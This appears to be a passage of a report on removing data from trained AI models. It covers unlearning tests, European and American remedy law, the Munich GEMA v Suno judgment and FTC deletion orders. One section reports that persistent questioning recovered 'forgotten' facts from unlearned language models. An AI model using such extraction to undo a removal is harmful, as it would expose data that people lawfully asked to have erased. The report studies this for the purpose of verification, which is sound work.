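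For language models, Gupta and colleagues increased the number of authors to be forgotten from 2 to 20. The four methods that change the weights kept their overall preservation scores between 0.48 and 0.53, which is encouraging, though each test was again a single batch. Two methods that work through the prompt instead were already weak at forgetting two authors and had almost no effect with 20. If a provider relies on one of these prompt methods, later requests could undo what it promised to earlier requesters, so it should rerun the tests for old requests whenever it carries out a new one.

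The sequence of removals can also affect the result. Saha and colleagues removed a category more thoroughly when they removed its members one by one than when they removed them all at once. Two providers with the same list of requests could therefore end up with different models, and testing one model would reveal little about the other.

### Why a clean score doesn't prove removal

Gupta and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft also checked whether authors who seemed forgotten really were. They compared the edited model's answers to ordinary questions with those of a model trained without the authors' data. A score of 1 would mean the two were statistically indistinguishable. Three of the four methods that change the weights scored above 0.9, and one reached 0.999.

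They then questioned the same models persistently, in ways meant to get around the removal. This recovered most of the supposedly forgotten information, at nearly the same rate as from the model before unlearning. In one example, the model treated with the method that had scored 0.999 output an author's exact birthplace. Asking the ordinary questions in seven other languages recovered very little, so a tester who only translated the questions would have missed the problem.

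The experiment was small, using one model with 3 billion weights, a fraction of the size of a leading chatbot, and 40 questions about two invented authors. Another AI model judged whether each answer revealed the information. A person who checked ten of its decisions agreed with seven, and in two of the other three it had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. The exact rates are uncertain, but the tested model gave so many correct answers that the main finding isn't in much doubt. The finding also matches the leakage that Wang and colleagues saw in image models.

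A test can also make a removal look worse than it was. Feng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests put a substantial amount of new information into the model. If the model then produces the forgotten fact, it may have learned it again from the test. They also found that results vary a lot from task to task. To prove that the blogger's treatment is still in the weights, her lawyer needs the chatbot to give a specific, correct detail that the lawyer didn't type in, with web search switched off.

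A requester and a provider can draw different conclusions from the same kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Direct prompts no longer produce the material | The provider has suppressed the obvious route |
| Indirect and persistent prompts fail too | Recovery is hard for the methods that the tester tried |
| The model supplies a correct detail that the prompt lacked | The system still has the material somewhere |
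| Records show that the provider trained the model from scratch without the data | The requester's own records didn't shape these weights |

A tester can't try every prompt, so prompting can't establish more than the second row. It therefore can't provide the guarantee of deletion that the EDPB's draft calls for from unlearning.

A provider can make its results more credible by having someone outside the team that edited the model write the test prompts and keep them secret from that team, so that nobody tunes the removal to the test. It should report removal and preservation scores for the same version of the model at the same settings. Otherwise, it could quote the removal score of a harsh edit and the preservation score of a mild one.

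The before-and-after comparison creates a privacy problem because the original weights still contain whatever the requester wants removed. The provider can generate and save the original model's pictures or answers for the neighbours and controls in advance, then delete the old weights once the new version has passed. It can reuse the saved results as a fixed baseline for later requests. Publishing the prompts that did bring the material back would show anyone how to undo the removal, so the provider can give them to the regulator in confidence and publish only the scores.

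## Weighing bystanders: what courts and regulators have done

Suppose the painter sues over *Harbour at Low Tide*, and the provider presents test results in court showing that the edit needed to remove the painting also makes the model clearly worse at loose watercolour. Three illustrators use the model for loose watercolour every week, but they aren't parties to the case and don't know about it. Whether the judge can consider their loss depends partly on the country and partly on the remedy the painter requests.

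Judges have faced similar conflicts over a patented sales method, an old film and blocked websites. In each case the claim was good, but the obvious remedy would have harmed people outside the dispute.

### Where European law mentions third parties

The EU's Enforcement Directive of 2004 (2004/48) lists the remedies that national courts must offer to owners of copyright, patents and other intellectual property. Article 3 requires all of these remedies to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and courts must avoid creating barriers to legitimate trade. The article doesn't mention users, but a judge can consider them when deciding whether a remedy is proportionate.

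Article 10 is more explicit. It covers corrective measures, meaning the recall of infringing goods, their permanent removal from the market, or their destruction. Under Article 10(3), the court must consider whether the remedy is proportionate to the seriousness of the infringement, and "the interests of third parties shall be taken into account". This wording strongly supports the illustrators, although lawyers could dispute whether a set of model weights counts as "goods".

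Article 12 lets EU countries allow their courts to award money instead of the normal remedy. A court can do this only if the infringer acted without intent or negligence, the normal remedy would cause it disproportionate harm, and money would reasonably satisfy the rightsholder. Because only harm to the infringer counts, a provider could mention the illustrators only as customers it expects to lose.

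Section 98 of the German Copyright Act likewise lets a rightsholder demand the destruction or recall of unlawful copies, but section 98(4) excludes those claims where the measure would be disproportionate in the particular case, and requires the court to consider third parties' legitimate interests. Section 98(5) also spares any separable part of a copy that isn't itself unlawful, so a publisher can remove an infringing chapter and keep the rest of the book. Nobody can separate a painting from a model's weights in this way, so a German court that found a copy in the weights would have to decide under section 98(4) whether destroying or altering the whole model was proportionate.

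Section 100 is Germany's version of Article 12. An infringer who was neither deliberate nor careless can pay a normal licence fee, and the law then treats the rightsholder as having consented to normal use. Bystanders would do best under this rule, because the model would stay unchanged. But AI developers have known for years that models memorise training material, so a developer that trained on unlicensed works will struggle to show that it took enough care.

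Third parties have less protection against an ordinary injunction, which is an order to stop infringing. Section 97 of the German copyright act, which provides for these injunctions, has no clause protecting third parties. In patent cases, by contrast, German courts have had to refuse an injunction since 2021 to the extent that it would cause disproportionate hardship to the infringer or to third parties. In a copyright case, the illustrators would have to rely on the general wording of Article 3. The painter's lawyer can therefore weaken the illustrators' position by asking the court to stop the provider from storing the painting rather than to order the copy destroyed, even though the provider might have to change the same weights in either case.

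### The American test and an old film

American judges have more discretion. The leading case, *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), began when a jury found that eBay's marketplace infringed a small company's patent. The trial judge refused an injunction. The appeals court said that a patent owner should get one in all but exceptional cases. The Supreme Court rejected both courts' reasoning and held that a claimant must show four things:

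1. it has suffered an injury that cannot be repaired;
2. money and other ordinary legal remedies can't adequately compensate it;
3. the balance of hardships between the two parties justifies an injunction;
4. "the public interest would not be disserved by a permanent injunction".

American courts apply the test in copyright cases too. The third factor compares only the claimant and the defendant, so courts can consider a bystander's loss only under the fourth. They weigh that loss against the public's interest in copyright, since people also benefit when artists can afford to keep painting.

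Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, added a point that favors AI providers. If a patented invention is a small component of a product and its owner mainly wants leverage in negotiations, damages may be enough, and an injunction may not serve the public. A model trained on millions of works is an extreme example of a product with small components. But the painter can reasonably reply that if a court lets the provider pay and carry on, it has in effect forced her to license a painting she may not want in the model at any price.

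An appeals court in California faced the same problem in 1988 with Alfred Hitchcock's *Rear Window*. The studio had re-released the film without permission from the man who by then owned rights in the short story it was based on. The court found infringement but observed that an injunction could keep a classic film from the public for many years, and thought that money could compensate the owner adequately. The Supreme Court later upheld the finding of infringement. The story ran through the whole film and could not be removed, which makes this case a closer match for a memorised work than most copying cases. But the audience would have lost the film completely, whereas the illustrators would still have a worse model.

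Destruction is also discretionary. Under section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act, a court "may order the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies, and of the moulds, master tapes and other articles used to reproduce them. A model that returns a memorised painting could fit either description. The section doesn't mention third parties, but "may" lets a judge refuse to order destruction, and "other reasonable disposition" allows a milder remedy.

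The New York Times invoked this section in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, seeking the destruction of every GPT model that incorporates its articles. Settlements can be narrower. Anthropic's agreement with authors over pirated books, worth at least $1.5 billion according to the trade news site PPC Land, required the company to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

### When a block also stops lawful material

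The EU's Court of Justice has said most about bystanders in three cases concerning the internet.

In *Scarlet Extended* (C-70/10, 2011), a Belgian court had ordered the internet provider Scarlet to make it impossible for its customers to share the music of SABAM, a collecting society, through file-sharing software. To comply, Scarlet would have had to inspect all its customers' communications, for an unlimited time and at its own expense. The Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't permit an order to install a filter with all these features, though it didn't forbid filtering in general. Besides the cost to Scarlet and the intrusion on privacy, the Court objected that the filter "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content", since some of the music might be out of copyright and some authors share their work free of charge.

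In *UPC Telekabel* (C-314/12, 2014), two film companies wanted UPC, an Austrian internet provider, to block kino.to, a site that offered pirated films. The Austrian court order required UPC to prevent access but didn't specify how, and UPC could avoid a penalty by showing that it had taken all reasonable steps. The Court of Justice accepted this kind of order on two conditions. The provider's measures must not needlessly deprive people of lawful information, and they must at least make the pirated films difficult to access and seriously discourage people from trying to access them.

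Since the judge in such a case doesn't choose the measures, nobody can check them in advance. The Court therefore required national law to let internet users go to court once they know what the provider has done. This gives bystanders an unusual right to be heard in a dispute between two companies.

The third case, *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19, 2022), concerned the rule that sites such as YouTube must make their best efforts to keep out works that rightsholders have identified. Poland asked the Court to annul parts of the rule, arguing that platforms would have to screen uploads automatically and would block lawful ones. The Court agreed that the rule restricts freedom of expression but upheld it because of its safeguards. Platforms must ensure that they don't block lawful uploads, whereas they owe rightsholders only their best efforts. Users can complain about a block and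 have a person review it. The Court added that a filter that can't properly distinguish lawful from unlawful content would violate freedom of expression, and that platforms don't have to block material if they would need an independent legal assessment to tell whether it is unlawful.

#### Applying the three rulings to weights

None of these cases involved a trained model, but the painter's provider could still use parts of them.

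| Ruling | What helps a bystander | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| *Scarlet Extended* | A permanent measure that reaches every customer needs a strong justification | Scarlet only carried other people's files, and editing weights doesn't involve monitoring anyone |
| *UPC Telekabel* | The provider must avoid needless harm to lawful uses, and users must be able to object | Someone who can't open a website knows it; the illustrators see only poor watercolours |
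| *Poland* | A measure that can't separate lawful from unlawful material is unacceptable | The safeguards come from a law about platforms that store users' uploads |

*Telekabel* is probably the most useful ruling because it uses the word "needlessly". If two methods remove *Harbour at Low Tide* about equally well and one does much less damage to other watercolours, a provider that picks the more damaging one has done needless harm. The same reasoning counts against removing the painter's name when her claim covers only one painting.

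The ruling also allows an imperfect remedy. Removal methods that withstand indirect prompts tend to do more damage to neighbours, so it matters a great deal whether the law requires the painting to be impossible to obtain or only difficult. Under *Telekabel*'s standard, the model provider could use a milder edit and tolerate some leakage. But the Court was considering an internet provider that gave access to somebody else's infringing site. If the weights contain an unlawful copy, the painter can argue that it is still a copy even if it's hard to extract.

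Her reply raises a larger difficulty. Scarlet and UPC were intermediaries that hadn't infringed anything themselves. Their customers had misused the connection, and it seems fair to protect such companies from excessive orders. A provider that trained on the painting without permission deserves less sympathy, but the illustrators have the same freedom to make and receive pictures whether or not their supplier broke the law.

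It is less certain that a worse picture counts as a restriction of that freedom. In the internet cases, a filter blocked existing lawful files. The illustrators can still get a picture of a harbour, but with muddier washes than before. A court might see this as a drop in product quality, which no fundamental right protects against. The argument for a restriction is stronger when an edit makes a subject practically unobtainable, as some methods did with most of the breeds related to "dog".

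### GEMA v Suno: six songs inside a music generator

A Munich case is closer to the painter's dispute than any of these. On 31 July 2026, a court there decided that a music generator unlawfully contained six songs. The generator, run by the American company Suno, turns lyrics and a short description into a finished recording within seconds. More than 10 million people had used it by May 2024, according to the full judgment, Munich Regional Court I's *LG München I, Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026). Free users can make ten songs a day, and for $10 a month subscribers can make 500 and use them commercially. Presumably very few of these people were interested in the six songs.

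GEMA, the collecting society that won against OpenAI over song lyrics in November 2025, had sued Suno in January 2025 over music rather than lyrics. Suno didn't dispute that it had trained on the songs, or that it had copied them from YouTube by bypassing a technical barrier against downloading.

GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in a song's original lyrics, its title and a style, without any instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They then entered the same prompt repeatedly.

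| Song | Style requested | Identical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain only) | Latino pop | 4 |

Suno makes two recordings for each prompt, so 176 prompts would produce about 350 versions of "Atemlos". GEMA gave the court one recording per song, the one with the most striking similarity. GEMA said other recordings also infringed, but didn't submit them.

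#### How the judges found the songs in the weights

Suno objected that lyrics largely determine a tune's rhythm and contour, so GEMA had steered the model towards the originals. The judges disagreed, reasoning that a composer can set the same words to quite different notes, as a slow ballad or a fast dance track. They also ruled out chance because the matching passages were too long and complex.

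Suno argued that its weights don't have room for even 1 per cent of the training data. The chamber considered this irrelevant because GEMA had never said that the model stored everything. The chamber only had to decide whether the weights contained six particular songs. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which also discards much of the original sound but is still a copy.

The judges considered themselves average listeners, refused to appoint a musical expert, and compared the recordings on their own. The generated "Forever Young" departed from the original verse melody by a single minor note. The chorus of "Rasputin" changed to a different key from the original's, and "Daddy Cool" had a keyboard instead of a guitar. The judges still recognised all six songs. An edit that only made the model play these songs slightly wrong would therefore not help a provider.

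Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* predicts that the finding about simple prompts will be central on appeal. The "Mambo No. 5" refrain took four attempts, which is convincing evidence that an ordinary user could get it. A result that GEMA selected from 176 attempts is weaker evidence, and the chamber rejected one of GEMA's claims for this reason. The right of "making available" covers works that people can access when they choose, which isn't true of a song that may take 176 tries.

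The chamber nevertheless found that the songs reached the public under a broader right. Suno had 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024, and the chamber reasoned that even one success in 176 attempts would be enough. That calculation is rather loose, because it gives about 12,500 infringing songs a month only if every visitor entered one such prompt, and most visitors don't type the words of "Atemlos". The chamber had better evidence in online tutorials that taught people to make cover versions with Suno by pasting in famous lyrics.

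#### What Suno must stop doing

The court issued four prohibitions, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Suno must not:

- copy the songs in the United States to train a music model;
- store them in Germany as parameters of such a model, as it did in versions 3.5 and 4;
- offer that model, or a service that uses it, in Germany;
- copy or publicly communicate adaptations like the recordings that GEMA submitted.

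Suno must also disclose its use of four of the works and the resulting revenue, and pay damages that the court has yet to set. The order about American training is unusual for a German court. According to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*, the judges based their jurisdiction on a statute that helps collecting societies but not other rightsholders, so the painter couldn't use it.

The second and third orders matter most to other users. They prohibit Suno from storing and offering the songs, in whole or in part, but don't require it to delete its model. Suno can choose how to comply, much as UPC could under the Austrian order, and its options would affect people very differently.

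| What Suno could do | Likely effect on other users |
|---|---|
| License the songs | None on the model's quality, though the price may go up |
| Retrain without the songs | Little loss in any genre, but the same prompts may give different results |
| Edit the weights to remove the songs | Possibly worse Schlager, disco and synth pop for users everywhere |
| Withdraw from Germany | German users lose the whole service, and everyone else keeps it unchanged |

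The orders don't include the *Telekabel* conditions. They don't require Suno to choose the option that does least harm to lawful users, and they give a German songwriter who loses the service no way to object. The third-party clause in section 98(4) didn't apply because GEMA asked for an injunction, information, damages and publication of the orders, but not for destruction.

#### What the chamber said about users

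Suno raised its users' interests, arguing that people use models for many lawful purposes, which the freedoms of information and art protect, and that a ban would be disproportionate. Munich Regional Court I responded in a short passage about the exception for text and data mining. It wrote that third parties' interests can count only indirectly in a claim against a provider. It added that other companies also have this technology, that a ban would leave lawful and licensed models on the market, and that Suno could avoid the injunction by taking a licence.

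The judges considered the public interest twice more, both times when applying American law to the training in the United States. In rejecting Suno's fair use defence, they wrote that the result wouldn't hold back progress, since not all models memorise their training data and developers can pay for it. They quoted an American judge who had called a similar warning from Meta "nonsense". They considered the public interest again when they applied the *eBay* test.

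| *eBay* factor | The chamber's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Irreparable injury | Suno was still using the songs, nobody could undo past copying, and GEMA couldn't know how many other similar recordings existed |
| Money isn't enough | Damages would cover the past, but nobody can predict how often the songs will appear in future |
| Balance of hardships | The composers' burden was heavier: Suno could have taken a licence, and had instead bypassed YouTube's protection |
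| Public interest | Other companies offer similar tools, so the public keeps access to the technology |

The chamber applied the *eBay* test only to the order about training in the United States, because the other three orders rest on German law, although PPC Land describes it as applying the test to the whole injunction. The training order affects present users of versions 3.5 and 4 the least, since those versions had finished training long before. The orders about storing and offering the model can take something away from those users immediately, but the chamber did not have to find that these orders would leave the public interest unharmed.

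The court's answer that users can turn to other providers is fair for someone who makes a birthday song twice a year, but a subscriber who has spent months learning which prompts work would lose more by switching. The answer also holds only if a lawful competitor of similar quality exists. If the other generators had trained on the same songs in the same way, GEMA could obtain the same order against each of them, and each court could say that users still had the remaining ones.

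The offer of a licence is a better answer in this case. GEMA wanted payment, and its *Court rules in favour of music creators* reports that Suno hadn't responded to repeated requests to license the works. If the claimant will sell a licence and the provider can afford it, users need not lose anything. But a licence won't help when the blogger wants her medical history gone or the painter refuses to license at any price.

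None of these passages discusses how removing six songs would affect the rest of the model. Suno referred to useful technology and creative tools in general, and the chamber replied in equally general terms. A provider could have argued more specifically, for example, that an edit removing "Big in Japan" would degrade a measured share of unrelated synth-pop songs, while a filter would stop the infringing output and degrade hardly any. The chamber might still have ruled for GEMA, since it considered the stored copy unlawful even if nobody ever hears it. But it would have had to explain why the gain to the composers justified the loss to those users.

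Section 100 couldn't have helped Suno either, because the chamber found the company at least negligent, and a negligent infringer can't use that section to pay compensation instead of obeying an injunction. The chamber mentioned the section, along with the patent rule on hardship to third parties, only as evidence that German judges are used to weighing fairness.

#### After the judgment

The judgment isn't final. Suno said it disagreed and was considering its options, including an appeal, according to Chorally's *German Suno ruling puts AI music licensing under the spotlight*. GEMA can enforce the orders before an appeal is decided, but it must first provide security of €150,000 for each of the four prohibitions. If a higher court reverses the judgment, that money can help compensate Suno, but not the users who lost the service in the meantime.

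The measures Suno described to the court all leave the model's weights unchanged. Suno said it had added a filter against pasting in copyrighted lyrics, restricted the use of artists' names, and set up a procedure for reporting infringing songs. GEMA replied that these measures could stop the model from returning a song but didn't remove the song from the model. The filter can also affect bystanders. For example, Suno might reject a songwriter's own published lyrics when she wants to hear them in a new arrangement.

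In April 2026, after the hearing, Suno also told the court that it no longer kept any weights on German servers. The court disregarded this because it came too late. It added that even a timely statement wouldn't have been enough, because German law normally requires an infringer to promise to stop and to accept a penalty for breaking that promise. Moving the weights abroad also wouldn't have removed the songs from them.

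Within two weeks of the judgment, Suno announced a licensing deal with the music company BMG, as Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports. Shortly beforehand, GEMA had launched a licensed training collection of about 178,000 sound files in more than 60 genres, according to Bristows. These arrangements suggest that disputes over music will often end with payment rather than with changes to a model, which is good for bystanders as long as the price doesn't drive smaller providers out of business.

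### Regulators that ordered whole models deleted

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has gone further than the Munich court by requiring companies to delete models because of how they obtained the data.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about face recognition, kept photos after people closed their accounts, and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos from closed accounts and any face recognition models and algorithms developed with users' pictures.

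WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. The FTC and the Justice Department said the company had collected the children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. In 2022 WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data, and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. Errors were more likely in areas with large Black or Asian populations. A 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from face recognition surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images along with the models and algorithms based on them.

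In its three orders, the FTC did not weigh what people who relied on the deleted models might lose. There were several reasons not to dwell on these losses. Everalbum had already shut down its photo app in 2020, so the remaining users were mostly the businesses that bought its face recognition. Rite Aid's customers were the people its system had harmed, so deleting it could only help them. Some families may have lost a useful feature of Kurbo, but the FTC was enforcing a law that forbids collecting children's data in this way, even if the result is useful.

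The orders were also settlements, so no judge had to decide, after hearing both sides, whether deletion went too far. Under American law, the FTC can treat a practice as unfair, and therefore illegal, only if "countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition" don't outweigh the injury. The test doesn't require the FTC to repeat that comparison when it chooses a remedy, and it doesn't apply when the charge is deception, as it was with Everalbum.

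These cases are poor precedents for deleting a chatbot or an image generator, because they involved specialised systems whose development depended on data the companies shouldn't have had or used in that way. The same order against a general model would take it away from millions of people because of a small part of its training data. One advantage of deletion over an edit is that everyone can see what they have lost.

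Under Recital 129 of the GDPR, measures taken by European data protection authorities should be "appropriate, necessary and proportionate" and should respect every person's right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them. The illustrators could cite that right, although an authority would probably reply that its measure is addressed to the provider and that it can't consult everyone who uses a model.

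Italy's data protection authority showed in 2023 how quickly a regulator can affect bystanders. At the end of March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing a lack of information for users, no clear legal basis for training, inaccurate answers and no age check. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for the whole country. The emergency order listed the risks to people's data but did not mention the effect on Italians who used the service for work or study. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after publishing more information, adding an age check and giving people in Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data in training.

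## Deciding who bears the cost and shaping the order

Suppose tests show that every available way of editing *Harbour at Low Tide* out of the weights spoils a tenth of other people's watercolours. Then either the painter has to accept a copy staying in the model, the illustrators have to accept a worse tool, or the provider has to pay for a new training run. Statutes often give the judge or regulator some discretion to choose among these outcomes, and legal scholars disagree about how to use it.

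### The requester's right comes first

The strictest view runs as follows:

1. The law gives the blogger control over her medical history, and the painter control over copies of her work.
2. The provider chose to mix everyone's material in one set of weights. It could have left out sensitive pages, bought licences, or trained in a way that makes removal easier.
3. Nobody may escape a duty by pointing to a difficulty of their own making.
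4. The provider must therefore remove the material, whatever that does to the model.

FTC officials have come closest to acting on this view. The agency's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, covered any algorithm that originated "in whole or in part" from that data. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, said the later Everalbum order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and opposes it because one unlawfully used 500-word blog post could force OpenAI to delete its main models. He cites Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters among the rule's defenders. They argued in 2024 for "strict and punitive enforcement" against companies that know far more about their models than any regulator does.

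The privacy scholars Hutson, Whitney and Conrad give the first premise a deeper basis in *Forget Me Not?*. They derive erasure from autonomy, dignity and control over personal information, and argue that a person's past data should not have to define who she is now. That fits the blogger's complaint well, because the chatbot still describes her to strangers as a patient. But they want the severity of a remedy to match the gravity of the harm, so they don't accept the strict conclusion. This position is milder than the one Hutson took with Winters.

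The third premise is fair to the provider, but the illustrators made no such choice and would bear much of the loss. According to Margot Kaminski's 2025 review in Jotwell, the legal scholar Christina Lee argues that deleting a model may have little effect on the company at fault, which may be elsewhere in the supply chain, while innocent businesses that built on the model lose their tools.

Defenders of the strict view can fairly reply that closing a restaurant for poor hygiene also disappoints its diners, but that is no reason to keep it open. If users' losses protected a provider from removal orders, the safest strategy would be to train on anything available and gain users quickly, and the right to removal would be weakest against the most popular models.

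This is a serious worry, but it mainly supports making the provider pay. Fines, damages and an order to retrain at the provider's expense can all do that without making anyone's watercolours worse. The strict view still supports a narrower rule, that a provider which knowingly took the risk can't count its own retraining costs against the request, though it can still bring evidence of what other people would lose. Even this rule doesn't fit every provider. As Wilf-Townsend points out, developers often rely on dataset suppliers whose descriptions of the contents are wrong. And if the blogger objects only after training, the provider may have done nothing wrong when it trained.

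### Bystanders count

The argument for protecting bystanders is that the illustrators have their own freedom of expression and information, which they don't lose because the provider broke the law. An edit that makes the model worse at loose watercolour restricts their lawful work to stop a copy they never asked for. A court should therefore weigh their loss and choose the remedy that harms the illustrators least while still protecting the painter well enough.

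Scholars defend this conclusion more readily than the premises. Wilf-Townsend doesn't claim that users have a right to a particular model. He relies on equity, the part of American law that lets judges fit a remedy to what is fair in the case, and proposes a test for ordering a model's deletion:

1. Estimate roughly how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If it is most of the value, deletion is usually appropriate.
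2. If it isn't, ask how blameworthy the provider was.
3. Compare the harm to the claimant if the model stays with the harm to the provider if it goes. Include third parties, who may depend on the model or may be victims of it themselves.
4. Check whether a filter, further training or unlearning would deal with the harm.

For the first step, he gives the example of John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules*. Nobody can say exactly what the book would add to GPT-4, but it clearly wouldn't account for much of the model's value. Kaminski objects that this step brings back the problem of pricing, which deletion had usefully avoided. Rough estimates seem good enough at the extremes, such as one novel in a vast dataset or a face recognition system trained only on unlawful photographs, but less so in between. A judge considering an edit instead needs to know how much of other people's lawful use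 it would destroy, which the provider can measure.

Bogen and colleagues reach a similar position from the technical side. They write that judges who consider unlearning as a copyright remedy will have to weigh its possible effects on unrelated content. They also identify an easily overlooked group, people who have a lawful use for the material being removed. For example, a critic may want to parody the painter's harbour, and no unlearning method can tell a parody from an infringing copy.

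Weighing can go wrong if a court only counts the people on each side, because one blogger will always lose to ten million users. Wilf-Townsend notices the same problem with owners of small copyrights. A few online essays look trivial beside a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but the interests of all the essayists together may not. He suggests dealing with their claims in one collective case. In an individual case, a court could compare what a typical illustrator would lose from a removal with what the blogger would lose from a refusal.

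The illustrators can accept that they have no claim to *Harbour at Low Tide* and still ask the court not to take more than the provider took. A harder objection to their position is that nobody is entitled to a product made unlawfully. An honest buyer of a stolen bicycle usually has to give it back, and the illustrators have been using a model made partly from other people's property. But returning a bicycle gives the owner only what was theirs, while an edit that spoils the model's ability to paint soft edges and wet paper also destroys things it learned from thousands of painters, which never belonged to this one.

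The illustrators' argument gets weaker as the unlawful share of the model grows. If a provider built nearly all of it from pirated works, there is little lawful material left to protect. The argument also doesn't give the illustrators a veto, since they can use another model or work by hand. Their interest is a good reason to choose one adequate remedy over another, but rarely a reason to leave the painter without one.

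### Pay instead of remove

A court can uphold the painter's right without ordering removal. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes who has an entitlement from how the law protects it.

| Protection | How it works | A painting inside a model |
|---|---|---|
| Property rule | Nobody may take the entitlement unless its holder agrees to sell, at a price she accepts | The provider must remove the painting or meet the painter's price |
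| Liability rule | Anyone may take it by paying a value that a public body sets | The provider keeps the painting and pays what the court decides |
| Inalienability | The holder may not sell it, at least in some circumstances | Even a willing painter couldn't license it |

The same thing can fall under all three. A man can refuse to sell his house to a neighbour, but a government can take it for a fair price, and he can't validly sell it while drunk.

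The argument for a liability rule has three premises. The painter's loss is mainly financial, so money can compensate her. A veto over a finished model gives her bargaining power out of proportion to that loss. Payment leaves the model intact for everybody else. If all three hold, the provider should pay her and leave the painting in the model.

Calabresi and Melamed illustrate the problem with vetoes with the example of a town that wants to turn 1,000 privately owned plots into a park. The owners value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million in total. The 100,000 townspeople would pay $100 each, or $10 million in total, so a sale could benefit everyone. But it may fail because owners hold out for a share of the extra $2 million. The state can avoid this by setting the price.

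A training set has far more owners than the park. Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, treats negotiation on that scale as impossible and finds that a mechanism applied afterwards, such as fair use, can leave society better off than traditional rights. This only partly supports paying, because a provider that wins on fair use pays nothing.

After training, the provider may have to negotiate with only one painter, but she has more bargaining power. Suppose a licence would have cost €500 before training, and retraining without her picture now costs €2 million. If she has a veto, she can demand almost any amount up to €2 million. Wilf-Townsend compares this to a tax on the developer's continued existence. If the negotiations fail, the illustrators lose as well.

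Courts have long dealt with a similar problem in buildings that stray over a boundary. Wilf-Townsend reports that American judges usually refuse to order demolition if the intrusion is small, removing it would be expensive, and the builder didn't know. The builder pays for the strip of land instead. He thinks the same reasoning could protect a model if:

- the unlawful data are a small and not especially valuable part of the training set;
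- the developer had no reason to doubt that they were lawful;
- retraining would be extremely expensive;
- the model is unlikely to do the claimant much further harm.

The second condition keeps companies from using the rule to force people to sell their work. A company that bypasses a technical barrier to collect songs, as Suno did, has chosen not to ask permission. In boundary cases, courts also tend to side against the person who built on a neighbor's land, and they still often order the building altered or removed.

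Payment could also address a loss that removal doesn't. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, warn that artists with a distinctive style may find new work nearly impossible to sell once a machine can produce cheap substitutes. The "learnright" they propose would compensate creators for the use of their work in training, so the painter, who can't have her style removed, could still be paid while other people continued to use the model to make work in her genre.

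Some artists want more than money. Malone and Pasquale (2026), in *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.’*, describe a year of protests by artists, actors and writers against training without authorisation. A court-imposed fee doesn't resolve that complaint, because it pays them without requiring their consent.

### Why personal data may need a different answer

The first premise of the argument for payment fails for the blogger. Calabresi and Melamed admit that an official price can be too low for an owner who is attached to her land, and no market sets a price for an account of the worst winter of someone's life. The EDPB lists control over one's own data as an interest at stake in scraping, and mentions dignity in connection with deepfakes. It also warns that indiscriminate collection may lead people to censor themselves. If companies could pay to keep patients'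 accounts of their illnesses, other patients might stop writing about theirs. Calabresi and Melamed say that this kind of harm, which falls on many outsiders and is hard to value, is a reason to forbid some sales altogether.

But "privacy isn't for sale" can mean either that the blogger may not sell her story or that nobody may force her to sell it. European law lets her consent to the use of her health data and later withdraw that consent, which gives her something close to a veto. Courts do award money for breaches of privacy, but it compensates her for past harm and doesn't buy the provider permission to continue. Money becomes the main remedy only where the data can't be removed, as with model weights that strangers have already downloaded.

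A court should decide whether payment is a suitable remedy by asking what the requester stands to lose. Payment suits a stock photograph or a pop song whose owner regularly sells licences, but it is a poor remedy for someone who wants to keep a secret, whichever statute protects it. Dividing cases into copyright and personal data is slightly too simple, because the blog is both a copyright work and a medical history, and a painter may refuse to license a picture of her dead child at any price.

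The provider should normally pay for the remedy, whatever it is. Where it is unclear whether an activity is worth its costs, Calabresi and Melamed would put the costs on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. The provider chooses the training data, which the blogger can't control, and the removal method, which the illustrators can't control. It will pass on some of the expense in higher prices, but this divides among its customers a loss that would otherwise fall on a few watercolourists.

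### What an order can contain

Lee compares orders about models to product recalls, which range from warning labels and minor repairs to a halt to production and refunds. European data protection authorities have a similar range of remedies. In a summary of the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, the lawyer Odia Kagan lists fines, temporary limits on processing, erasure of part of a dataset and, in some cases, deletion of the model. An order can also set more precise terms that fall between a fine and deletion, and it can combine several of them.

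#### Filter now and exclude at the next training run

The provider immediately blocks the material in the model's output and leaves it out when it next trains a model. The requester gets quick relief, other users keep an undamaged model, and the provider can correct a filter that blocks too much. Hutson and colleagues recommend a similar combination, with light filters for daily use and heavier removal for legally significant requests, partly because the heavier methods leave a record auditors can check.

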